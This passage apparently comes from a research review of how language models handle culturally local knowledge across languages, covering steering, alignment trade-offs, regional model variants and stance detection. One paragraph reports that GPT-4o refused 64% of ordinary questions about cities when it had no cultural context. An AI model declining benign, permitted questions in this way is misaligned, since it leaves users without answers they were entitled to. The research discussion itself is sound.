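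The push worked far better late in the model than in the middle. In the instruction-tuned model, applying it at layer 20 raised cultural accuracy by 1.2 points and slightly lowered universal accuracy. Applying it at layer 28 raised cultural accuracy by 7.6 points and left universal accuracy about the same. Steering towards English worked best near layer 20.

The model's internal representations help explain why. When it processes universal questions, its representations of different languages overlap in the middle layers, where it seems to handle content that is independent of language. Shifting the representations towards English in those layers can help the model answer a Greek question using facts it learned in English. For cultural questions, the representations stay apart in the middle layers and begin to converge only in deeper ones, so the middle layers are a poor place to adjust the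 local part of the answer.

In earlier layers the two vectors lie close to the same line, so moving along one also means moving along the other, in the same or the opposite direction. By layer 28 they are nearly perpendicular, and pushing the representation towards the local answer hardly changes how English it is. The angle is weak evidence on its own, and less convincing than the accuracy at each layer, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

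*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) supports the broad picture, finding that early layers respond to words that identify a culture, while later ones contain richer cultural meaning. But the exact depths do not carry over to every model and vector. Al Ghussin and colleagues steered a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with vectors that captured only the difference between languages, and got their best results at layers 2 to 8. Across the models they tried, steering with these vectors raised the score for any one place by at most 1.5 points and lowered it for some places.

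Han and colleagues' final method, surgical steering, combines both pushes, towards English at layer 20 and towards the local answer at layer 28.

| Starting model | Universal accuracy, before → after | Cultural accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 58.9% → 59.4% | 47.6% → 55.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 59.7% → 60.1% | 46.9% → 54.4% |
| Cross-lingually optimized | 60.8% → 61.0% | 44.3% → 50.9% |

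After steering, even the cross-lingually optimized model did better on cultural questions than the original, unaligned model did without it. But steering helped the unaligned model too, and the gap between them grew from 3.4 points when neither was steered to 4.5 when both were. The local vector comes from questions that name the country, so it supplies information that none of the models had before. The improvement therefore doesn't show that steering restored what alignment removed.

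Han and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses some cultural knowledge and irretrievably loses some. Their results include a loss that this kind of steering cannot repair, but "irretrievably" is too strong because adding one fixed vector to every question is a crude way to look for knowledge. A better way would be to ask the aligned model the original questions with the country named.

### How much naming the country helps

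When GPT-4o is asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answers green, which is the usual colour there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap:

gap = accuracy when the prompt names the country − accuracy when the language is the only clue

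They measured it for Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. For the first term, they put a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" before a question in English. For the second, they asked the question in Turkish without that sentence. The questions covered common names, large cities and customs, and each had two options, one of them American. They also tested prompts that named the user's language but no country.

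| Model | Language is the only clue | Prompt names the language | Prompt names the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 64.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4% | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 88.5% | 89.2% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the smallest Llama model made almost no use of the language of the question. Once the prompt named the country, it did as well as GPT-4o. On this test, then, the larger models were better at using the language as a clue, but had no more local knowledge. Starting the prompt with just one word from the culture, such as "baklava" or "lira", also cut the gap sharply. In Bengali, it fell from 68 points to 28 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya, a model built to be multilingual.

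With two options, a model can succeed just by avoiding the American one, so Veselovsky and colleagues also gave Gemma 2 9B five options, one from each country. The model scored between 22% and 42% when language was the only clue. It scored between 84% and 91% when the prompt named the country, so it evidently could tell Turkish answers from Russian ones.

Caution may explain some of the gap for GPT-4o. It refused 64% of the questions about cities when given no cultural context, and refusing to guess where a stranger lives doesn't necessarily show a lack of cultural knowledge. The test also favours knowledge that is easy to find, such as Istanbul and the most common Turkish names, which appear in text from all over the world. Naming the country may help much less with knowledge found mainly in text from the region, because the model may lack it.

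All five models that Veselovsky and colleagues tested on open-ended writing produced more uniform stories and other short texts when told where the user lived, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated them more stereotyped. Steering Gemma 2 9B kept more of the variety but recovered only part of the accuracy. It also lowered the model's score by 2 to 4 points on a test of general knowledge and by 8 to 11 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

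Steered answers could also refer to the wrong country. With the vector for Turkey, a request for a local recipe produced muhammara, which the output itself described as Syrian. With the vector for Bangladesh, a request for a traditional dance produced Bharatanatyam, which comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. These are single examples, but they are a reason not to treat a higher score as proof that a vector represents one country.

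### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

The gap also appears in newer models and for facts they certainly have. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as a thermometer bought from the French retailer Fnac. The user then asked about a picture, for instance what temperature it showed, and the researchers checked whether the model answered in the unit used in that country.

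With one clue, the best model from each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two it was almost always right. The models chose the right units much less often. When the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models chose the right units almost as often as they named the right country. Smaller models improved but still fell short. Miao and colleagues conclude that the models can identify a user's background and recall a country's conventions, but do not combine the two unless prompted.

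This supports the idea of suppressed knowledge, although nobody had aligned these models for the experiment. A model can fail to localize because it doesn't connect the clue to the answer. Cross-lingual alignment could make that worse by weakening the clue, even if the model still knows the fact.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a country. In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer in about 50% of responses. Models that favoured no country would have given it in 26%, because other countries sometimes share the American answer. Indonesia's drinking age, for example, is also 21. Models trained to follow instructions gave the American answer more often than their pretrained versions did.

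In most of these cases, however, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one (17.5% of responses). The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5%. Instruction-tuned models tended to list more answers, and the increase in the number of answers closely tracked the increase in American ones (r = 0.95). A multiple-choice test cannot capture this behaviour because the model has to pick one answer, even if it would have told a Greek speaker "112 in Greece, 911 in the United States". Han and colleagues' scores may therefore overstate how often a user would go without the local answer.

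Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that the models favoured some countries over others that share their language, such as France over Haiti, Mali and Congo. A test that scores every question in French by the answer for France would count this preference as good localization.

### Attempts to repeat or avoid the loss

Han and colleagues tested one size of one model, so replication matters. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a replication. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B for consistency only on questions that have the same answer everywhere. The most reliable method, direct consistency optimization, trains a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language. It raised consistency on the kind of question used in training by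 6 to 20 points.

Greater consistency across languages mostly did little harm to local answers. On GeoMLAMA, a set of 125 questions about local facts and customs, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, with no general decline. On the most relevant questions, those whose correct answer differs between English and the other language, Qwen's accuracy rose by 0.5 points in Chinese and 1.7 in Persian. Qi and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between consistency and local accuracy is "not inevitable".

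This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only 100 questions had different answers in English and Chinese, so a loss as large as the 3.4 points in Han and colleagues' experiment would be three or four questions. The training also had little effect outside its own domain, so it was unlikely to do much damage there. Models trained on short factual statements became hardly more consistent on general multiple-choice questions.

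The open-ended version of BLEnD is a harder test because the model has to write its own answer. The effects of training on commonsense questions carried over to other multiple-choice questions. But on open-ended BLEnD in languages other than English, Gemma 3 lost 4.3 points after this training, while Qwen2.5 gained 0.7. Both models became more consistent on general knowledge, Gemma 3 by 7.2 points and Qwen2.5 by 6.2. Similar gains in consistency can therefore come with a clear loss on local questions in one model and no loss in another.

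Greater consistency is also of little value by itself. Qi and colleagues tried a method that adjusts a model's representations while it runs, and in one case the method made Aya 26.5 points more consistent but 27.2 points less accurate. The model had begun choosing the same option letter nearly every time, whatever the question or language.

Several other projects from 2026 try to limit what alignment changes. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) separates the language-dependent part of a model's representations from the rest and aligns only the rest. The paper suggests that this may reduce cultural losses, but that would require local knowledge to be in the language-dependent part. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) lets a developer set a different strength of alignment for each pair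 of languages. A weaker setting could keep Greek answers from shifting too far towards English ones, but it would apply to every topic. Weakening alignment to preserve local emergency numbers would also weaken it for facts that should be the same in both languages, such as the share of water in the body.

*Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) uses consistency across languages to improve cultural answers. The method compares a model's own answers to a question in several languages, selects those that seem reliable, and trains the model on them. It improved results on BLEnD in English and largely preserved general reasoning, but results got worse in some languages with little data. The English result shows that sharing knowledge between languages can help with local questions, because a model may have learned a fact about Greece in Greek but be asked about it in English.

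### Whether the loss is necessary

In Han and colleagues' set-up, language is the only clue to the user's country, so a model that ignores language differences must give some users a foreign answer to questions like the one about the emergency number. The question about the share of water in the body creates no such conflict, because its answer doesn't depend on the country. A model could in principle give local answers to the first kind of question and consistent answers to the second, provided it can tell them apart. Qi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate the two kinds using a model's internal representations. It could also separate them from the wording alone, so the result may reflect how people wrote the questions rather than any grasp of what is cultural.

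Consistency across languages and cultural localization don't conflict when the model knows the user's country. A Greek speaker in Melbourne needs the emergency number 000, whether they ask in Greek or English. Resck and colleagues design their training around this case. They state who the user is, and measure separately whether the answers agree across languages and whether they suit that user. Both measurements are necessary because a model can give the same wrong answer in every language.

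The experiments therefore suggest that the trade-off comes from particular methods and from leaving the model to infer the country from the language. The methods that Han and colleagues tested did make local answers worse, and steering did not remove the trade-off, since among the three steered models in the table above, those with higher universal scores still had lower cultural ones. But steering the unaligned model improved both of its scores, and Qwen became more consistent without measurably worse local answers, neither of which could happen if the trade-off were strict.

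## What locally adapted models gain at home and lose elsewhere

The experiments on cross-lingual alignment tested whether greater generality harms local answers, which is one half of Zaghouani's claim. The other half is that adapting a model to one place improves its answers there and worsens them elsewhere. Testing this requires measuring the model's performance both in that place and elsewhere, before and after the adaptation.

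Suppose a Greek ministry adapts a general model, and the model's accuracy on questions about Greece rises from 60% to 70%. If its accuracy on questions about Korea falls from 55% to 45%, the model has lost portability. If its accuracy on Korea stays at 55%, the adaptation has done no harm there, even though the model now scores 15 points higher on Greece. A gap between an adapted model's accuracy at home and abroad is therefore not evidence that adaptation made it less accurate abroad.

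### How adaptation could reduce portability

A model trained from scratch on regional text has no earlier knowledge to lose, so any weakness elsewhere comes from gaps in its training text. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan et al., 2026) gives the example of EuroLLM-9B, which was trained on more than 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 35 languages, including the 24 official languages of the European Union.

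Continued pretraining takes an existing general model and trains it further to predict text, using local material. AI Singapore made its SEA-LION models by training versions of Llama and Gemma on 200 billion tokens of English, computer code and Southeast Asian languages. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) adapts a small Gemma model using 5 billion tokens for each of five language families. Continued pretraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material badly degrades a model's existing abilities. The same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) serve every language, and training on Thai changes them to reduce errors in Thai, even if errors in Swahili increase. SEA-LION's training mixture included English, which helped preserve the model's ability in that language, but it included no Swahili.

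How often this happens is unclear. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that several studies found severe forgetting in older translation systems, but that the evidence for large language models is mixed.

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose facts, but it may only change the model's defaults. A model fine-tuned on Greek conversations might give 112 as the emergency number by default but still give 911 when a user mentions Canada. A deployer could fix this with a line in the prompt, but that would not help if the model had lost the Canadian number.

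Developers can limit forgetting with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a layer's original table of parameters, W, and learns only a correction made from two narrow tables:

new W = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that training so few numbers protects a model only partly, because a new language may still require large changes to the model's internal representations.

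Merging averages the parameters of two models with the same design:

merged parameter = (1 − α) × global parameter + α × regional parameter

If a parameter is 1.0 in the global model and 2.0 in the regional one, α = 0.25 gives 1.25. This moves the regional model part of the way back towards the global one without more training. Developers hope to keep most of the gain at home and undo most of the damage elsewhere, but they have to test the result because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its parameters.

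### Tiny Aya's regional variants

Cohere's Tiny Aya models, released in 2026, come closest to a controlled comparison. Salamanca and colleagues pretrained one 3.35-billion-parameter model on 70 languages. They then fine-tuned it on data from all regions to make Global, and on three narrower mixtures to make regional models. Earth is mainly for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Asia-Pacific and Europe. They merged each regional model with Global, trying several merging formulas and strengths, and kept the version that did best on regional tests without becoming less safe.

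All four variants have the same size, pretraining and vocabulary, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The comparison is imperfect, however, because only Global went through a short round of preference training directly.

The table covers translation from English. Each cell gives a region's share of the variant's fine-tuning data, followed by the variant's average difference from Global. The difference is in points of ChrF, a 0–100 score for how closely the characters of a translation match those of a human one. The averages are based on Salamanca and colleagues' scores for each language.

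| Languages tested | Share in Global | Earth | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 African | 10.0% | 13.2%, +0.9 | 0.1%, −6.1 | 0.0%, −8.3 |
| 8 South Asian | 10.1% | 1.6%, −3.8 | 34.1%, −0.8 | 1.5%, −3.4 |
| 13 Asia-Pacific | 15.5% | 0.7%, −6.5 | 1.8%, −3.7 | 19.2%, +1.7 |
| 30 European | 38.9% | 51.1%, +0.9 | 3.9%, +0.5 | 47.9%, +1.2 |
| 5 West Asian | 7.9% | 10.4%, +1.6 | 1.1%, −1.0 | 9.7%, +2.4 |

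Earth and Water gained a little in their own regions and lost much more in regions that their data left out. Global averaged only 28 points on the African languages, so Water's 8.3-point deficit is more than a quarter of Global's score. Salamanca and colleagues advise against using the regional models for languages outside their focus.

The data shares may explain why the gains and losses are so unequal. African languages rose only from 10% of the data in Global to 13% in Earth, but fell to zero in Water. A regional model that kept a few per cent of every other region's data might have lost much less. In Fire, the European languages' share fell by nine tenths, yet their average performance rose slightly, and it was unchanged without Serbian. The base model had probably learned the European languages well enough in pretraining to need little further training.

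The paper's text reports that Fire gained an average of 5.5 points in South Asia, its home region, but the scores by language show an average loss of 0.8, with Tamil falling from 37 to 30. (For Earth in Africa, the text reports a gain of 1.7 points, and the scores show 0.9.) On a second translation test, Fire beat Global by 1 point on the same eight South Asian languages. Tripling the home region's share of the data therefore helped surprisingly little.

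These losses may not be forgetting, because Water and Global started from the same base model and only Global was then trained on African languages. Water may have kept all of the base model's ability and missed only the improvement that this training would have brought. Scores for the base model would settle this, but the comparison does not include them. The comparison does show that choosing a narrow training mixture makes a model less portable, even after merging.

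The regional models were also less consistently safe across languages. Global responded safely to at least 87% of harmful requests in each of the ten languages tested, while the lowest rate in any language was 83% for Water and about 78% for Earth and Fire. These rates include gains from merging. Salamanca and colleagues found that models were safest in the languages included in their fine-tuning data.

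### Translation skill and local knowledge

A variant that writes a region's languages better does not necessarily know more about the region. Salamanca and colleagues also used NormAd, a test that describes a social situation in a named country and asks whether a person's behaviour is acceptable there. With the stories in local languages, Fire scored lower than Global in South Asia (67.8% against 69.1%) and higher in the Americas (73.0% against 68.6%). With the stories in English, Fire instead led by 4.4 points in South Asia and trailed by 2.8 in the Americas. A real home advantage should not depend on the language of the story, so most of these differences are probably noise or effects of language.

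On BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about particular places, the four variants' average scores across 16 countries and regions ranged from 31.9% to 33.3% when they were asked in local languages. Earth translates into Hausa much better than Global does, scoring 39 points to Global's 31, but when asked in Hausa about everyday life in northern Nigeria, Earth answered 10.3% of the questions correctly and Global 11.2%. Both answered 23.5% correctly when asked in English.

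Both models therefore had some knowledge of northern Nigeria that they could not use in Hausa. A model can score low in a local language because it lacks the knowledge or because it has a weak grasp of the language, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

### Three gaps

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate them for about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked each model two kinds of multiple-choice question. General questions, such as those about science, have the same answer everywhere. Local questions came from regional exams and benchmarks, and native speakers confirmed that these questions were about the local culture. The models answered both kinds in the local language and in English.

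The local questions might simply be harder than the general ones, so the researchers could not compare raw accuracy. They used the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives every question a difficulty b and every test-taker an ability θ on the same scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. A fall from 95% to 90% is larger on this scale than a fall from 55% to 50%, because it doubles the number of errors, while the fall from 55% to 50% raises it by only about a ninth.

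Zhang and colleagues gave each model four abilities, one for each combination of question type and language, and defined three gaps:

GlobalGap = ability on general questions in the local language − ability on them in English

LocalGap = ability on local questions in the local language − ability on them in English

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much weaker the model is in the local language. LocalGap combines that weakness with any advantage of asking about a culture in its own language. Subtracting one from the other is meant to leave only that advantage.

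GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was negative for every model and language. At that average, a model with a 70% chance of answering a general question correctly in English would have a 51% chance in the local language. LocalGap was positive mainly for languages with plentiful text, such as Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42). But KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases, even where the model did better on local questions in English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can often access local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that their weaker grasp of the language hides this.

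Translation could account for part of that result. The general questions were first written in English, and the local ones in the local language. If translation always makes a question a little harder for a model, by an amount t, then GlobalGap is too low by t and LocalGap is too high by t, which makes KnowledgeGap too high by 2t. The average gaps range from roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on how much text the language has, so a t between 0.35 and 0.48 could eliminate them. Native speakers removed poor translations of the local questions, so t is probably smaller than that, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

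Differences between models are more reliable, because every model was tested on the same translations. In Chinese, the KnowledgeGap of Chinese-made models was 0.70 higher than that of other models. The advantage was 0.60 for models from the United Arab Emirates in Arabic and 0.30 for French models in French. Two pan-European models showed no such advantage across four European languages. Each of these groups contains two to six models.

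### Five adapted models

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models whose developers had each adapted a general model to one language. The table gives each model's gaps in that language, with the difference from the average general model in the same language in brackets.

| Model | Language | LocalGap | GlobalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krikri-8B | Greek | +0.39 (+0.65) | −0.44 (+0.33) | +0.83 (+0.32) |
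| Meltemi-7B | Greek | +0.48 (+0.74) | −0.47 (+0.30) | +0.94 (+0.44) |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Polish | +0.75 (+0.64) | −0.41 (+0.25) | +1.16 (+0.40) |
| PersianMind | Persian | +0.14 (+0.18) | −0.55 (+0.34) | +0.69 (−0.16) |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | Arabic | +0.31 (+0.36) | −0.23 (+0.52) | +0.54 (−0.16) |

All five locally adapted models did better on local questions in the local language than in English, and all had narrowed the general language gap. KnowledgeGap was above average only for the Greek and Polish models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adaptation added cultural knowledge to those models, but mainly improved how the Persian and Arabic models handled the language.

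That explanation is plausible, but each gap compares a model's performance in another language with its own performance in English, so a gap can improve because the model got worse in English. Suppose adaptation leaves a model's ability on general questions at 0.4 in Greek but lowers it from 1.2 to 0.8 in English. GlobalGap then improves from −0.8 to −0.4, although the model is no better in Greek. KnowledgeGap has the same weakness, since it rises if the model gets worse at answering questions about Greek culture in English.

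The baseline also makes the effect of adaptation uncertain, because the researchers compared each adapted model with an average of general models that differ from it in size, age and training. Comparing Krikri with the Llama model its developers adapted would isolate that effect. The researchers also tested each adapted model only in its own language, so the results don't show how well it would do in another country.

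### Can one general model lead everywhere?

A country that wants good local answers can adapt a model or use the best general one. Romanou and colleagues tested four leading commercial models and about twenty open-weight models (which anyone can download) on INCLUDE-2.0. The table shows the accuracy of some of these models in the original languages. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All questions | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
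|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.1% | 79.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5% | 65.4% | 45.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.1% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| Apertus 70B | 38.5% | 45.1% | 32.2% |
| Tiny Aya Fire | 37.0% | 38.5% | 32.7% |
| Tiny Aya Global | 34.9% | 35.9% | 30.1% |

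Every commercial model scored higher on average than every open-weight model, the best of which was Gemma 4. All the models were less accurate on region-embedded knowledge, which is recorded mainly in local sources, than on region-anchored knowledge. The average drop was about as large for the open-weight models as for the commercial ones, and the commercial models therefore lead on local facts as well.

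Averaged over 91 languages, all three regional versions of Tiny Aya scored 0.5 to 2.1 points higher than Global. If regional fine-tuning had destroyed much knowledge of other places, these averages should have been lower. This is weak evidence against such a loss, because the averages mix home and foreign languages, and the models scored so close to random guessing that their scores had little room to fall.

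Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average but did not lead in 36 of the 91 languages, and its deficit was statistically significant in eight of those. Romanou and colleagues name the leaders for twenty languages, and all of them are general models, so these results do not show an advantage for local models. Some of the leads over Gemini are also trivial. In Turkish, GPT-5.5 scored 94.8% to Gemini's 94.3%, and in Oromo, a small Gemma model led with 27.0%, barely better than chance. The gap was more serious in Maithili, where a mid-sized Gemma model scored 47.1% and Gemini 37.1% on 245 questions.

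A local model could add the most where all the general ones fail. Romanou and colleagues call a fact "knowledge-dark" if the tested models as a group did no better than chance on it, both in the original language and in English, which probably means the models never learned it. Overall, 13.6% of region-anchored and region-embedded questions were knowledge-dark, but the share was 34% for questions from Ghana and 30% for those from Nigeria.

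The results also fit the idea that a model's weak grasp of a language can hide its local knowledge. On questions that involve a region, all four commercial models scored 4 to 10 points higher in the original language than in English, while eighteen of the twenty open-weight models scored higher in English. But GPT-5.5 translated the questions, and people did not check all of the translations, so poor ones may have lowered some of the English scores.

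Adapting a model to a language does not necessarily adapt it to every country where people speak it. Asking in Spanish instead of English raised the models' average accuracy across Spanish-speaking countries by 0.2 points. It raised accuracy by 2.3 points for Costa Rica and lowered it by 4.4 points for Panama, though the Panama figure rests on only 40 questions. A developer who measured only the average for Spanish would miss these differences. The figures measure changes in accuracy, so a country with a large gain may still have low accuracy. Salamanca and colleagues had a related problem when they chose their regions. They made no variant for the Americas, partly because their tools and data could not reliably distinguish Brazilian from European Portuguese.

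### Specialisation, size and budget

Locally adapted models are often small because their developers have less money, so when one does badly abroad, its size may be the reason. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison at equal size. It has 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 languages, and models had to produce answers instead of choosing from a list. On the 84 French questions, CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 13.1%, while a general Qwen model of the same size scored 3.6%.

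These percentages correspond to 11 and 3 correct answers. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as a trend, not a controlled experiment, since the two models differ in much besides their share of French text. The comparison suggests that specialisation can help a small model at home, but they report no scores for CroissantLLM in other languages, so it doesn't show whether specialisation weakens the model there.

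Size and training matter far more on this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.7 on the same French questions, on a measure that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on the questions a model attempts. INCLUDE-2.0 shows a similar effect within the Gemma 3 family, where scores on region-embedded knowledge rose from 36.1% with 4 billion parameters to 46.9% with 27 billion. Tiny Aya's regional variants, by comparison, beat Tiny Aya Global by at most 2.6 points.

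Chen and colleagues found one pattern among large models that looks like the trade-off. Doubao 2.0 Pro, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, beat GPT-5.5 in Chinese by 55.7 to 44.5 but trailed it in all ten other languages, by 28 points in Thai but only 3 in Portuguese. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored both in every language, which is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between existing models. Gemini also graded the answers, which may have favoured it.

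A deployer who can choose among existing models may therefore not face a trade-off, while a developer with a small model and a fixed budget does. Salamanca and colleagues cite a well-known tendency for performance in each language to fall as developers add languages to a model of fixed size. The model has limited capacity, and the languages interfere with one another. On a test of school mathematics, small models show how differently developers can spend that capacity:

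| Model | Pretraining tokens | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 trillion | 97% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 92% | 16% |
| Tiny Aya Global, 3.35B | 6 trillion | 72% | 48% |

Gemma was trained on less text than Tiny Aya and still did much better in English, so the amount of text does not explain these results. The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference, although the developers also used different training methods. Tiny Aya's higher accuracy in Hausa came with lower accuracy in English. Because mathematics has the same answers everywhere, this is a trade-off in language skill rather than in knowledge of Nigeria.

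### Missing tests abroad

Few studies have tested national and regional models outside the places they were built for. Salamanca and colleagues note that SEA-LION achieves leading results on Southeast Asian benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether it became worse at questions about Peru. None of the comparisons above tests SEA-LION or the Latin American model Latam-GPT outside its own region. For now, people who say that such models perform poorly elsewhere are relying mostly on the general risk of forgetting and on the losses of small models like Tiny Aya.

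Zhang and colleagues included Jais-2, an Arabic-centred model from the United Arab Emirates, among the models with a home advantage. But their gaps compare a model's answers in two languages, so a model that answered questions about Japan equally badly in both would have a LocalGap of zero, the same as one that answered them equally well. Comparing Jais-2's accuracy on Japanese questions in their data with that of a general model of similar size could show whether it loses accuracy outside its home region.

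Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, was tested on INCLUDE-2.0, a broad international benchmark. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 16 points lower than a Llama model of the same size. The developers designed Apertus for use around the world, so this gap doesn't show that fitting a model to Switzerland makes it worse elsewhere. INCLUDE-2.0 also has no questions from Switzerland, so the model's foreign scores can't be compared with a home score.

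Even a proven loss abroad matters less when a deployer can switch models. A company that expands from Kenya to Indonesia can replace Tiny Aya Earth with Tiny Aya Water. Fine-tuning each variant took less than a day on 16 graphics processors. Good local data for a new variant is harder to obtain than the computing power, especially for languages like Hausa, and someone has to test each new variant separately.

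## Political text, disputed questions and who sets the local standard

Unlike exam questions about a country, much of the political work people give to language models has no answer that someone can look up. A ministry may want to know how many public comments oppose a trade agreement, or a platform may want to know which posts are hateful. The right label depends on what the writers meant, and sometimes on who is judging.

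### What a stance label records

Stance detection means deciding whether a text's writer is for or against something, called the target. The same words can support one target and oppose another. One Swiss election candidate wrote that they wanted open borders for goods and responsible citizens, and pasted this comment under two questions. It counts as support for a free trade agreement with the United States and as opposition to leaving Schengen, the agreement that removed routine checks at many European borders. A model that lacks information about Schengen can hardly get the second label right.

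*X-stance* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2020) describes the dataset that contains this comment. The data come from Smartvote, a website where Swiss candidates answer political questions with yes, rather yes, rather no or no, and can add a short comment to explain their answer. The dataset has about 67,000 of these comments, in German, French and Italian, on more than 150 questions. Each comment's label is the candidate's own answer, reduced to for or against, so no annotator had to guess what the writer meant.

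Some labels are very hard to predict from the comments alone, because Smartvote shows each candidate's answer next to the comment and candidates don't need to repeat it. One candidate, responding to a question about complete freedom for shop opening hours, wrote that Sunday should remain a day of rest. The candidate's answer was "for", but the model that Vamvas and Sennrich trained gave that label a probability of 0.1%. Another candidate was for talks on joining the European Union within four years but called them probably unrealistic. A person who saw only the comments would probably get both labels wrong.

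A political label can become ambiguous when institutions change. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models place 80 parties from the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, one of which runs from opposing the regime to supporting it. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew Syria's Ba'athist government and now governs the country. On this scale, five models gave it −10 or −9 and four gave it between +7 and +8, with American and Chinese models in both groups. Their explanations cited the same events, but "the regime" meant the old government in some and the new one in others.

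The average of the nine scores is about −2, a position that none of the models gave. The median is −9, but it would jump to about +7 if a single model's score moved to the other side of the scale. Gara therefore publishes such cases as a range. Three language models, working blind, classified the 22 widest disagreements on this scale and attributed 64% of them to interpretation. No human has checked this classification yet, but the Syrian case is clearly a matter of interpretation even without that check. A sharper definition would have to specify which order counts as the regime, which is itself a political judgement.

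Averaging ratings works better when the raters answer the same question. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) compared how GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and human experts rated how democratic countries are. Both models matched the experts almost perfectly on countries where the experts agreed. On countries that were harder to rate, GPT-4o gave lower ratings than the experts and Llama 3.1 gave higher ones, so the average of the two models' ratings was much closer to the experts' ratings.

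### The Swiss example

Zaghouani uses X-Stance to illustrate how an evaluator might examine a stance detection system, but ran no system on the data and reports no results. The evaluator would check how the system handles indirect opposition and the term "cantonal autonomy", how confident it is in Italian, and whether its errors fall more heavily on speakers of minority languages or people from underrepresented cantons.

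The dataset as published would support only part of this audit. It doesn't mark which comments are indirect or which use a term in a local sense, so experts would have to add those labels. It also leaves out the candidates' personal details, which rules out a comparison of cantons. It does allow a comparison of languages, and Vamvas and Sennrich made one by training M-BERT, an early multilingual model, on only German and French comments and then testing it on Italian ones as well.

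They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's "for" verdicts that are right) and recall R (the share of the comments that are really "for" that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A precision of 90% and a recall of 60% give an F1 of 72%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Test comments | Macro-F1 |
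|---|---|
| German and French, questions seen in training | 76.6 |
| Italian, questions seen in training | 70.2 |
| German and French, new questions on familiar topics | 68.4 |
| German and French, new topics | 69.9 |

Performance fell 6.4 points on Italian, the new language, and 8.2 points on new questions in a familiar language. All the writers were candidates in the same country who answered translations of the same questions. The Italian result therefore estimates the effect of changing the language while the institutions stay much the same. It does not measure the effect of moving to another political system. It is also not evidence that a system trained on Italian would treat Italian speakers worse, because the researchers deliberately left Italian out of the training data.

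### One language, several political settings

MARASTA has the opposite design, covering several political settings in one language. It contains more than 4,500 Arabic sentences on two controversial topics each for the Maghreb, Egypt, the Levant and the Gulf. About half are in standard Arabic and half in the region's dialect. Zaghouani, who helped build the collection, cites it as confirmation that label categories made for one political culture do not transfer reliably to others, even within one language family.

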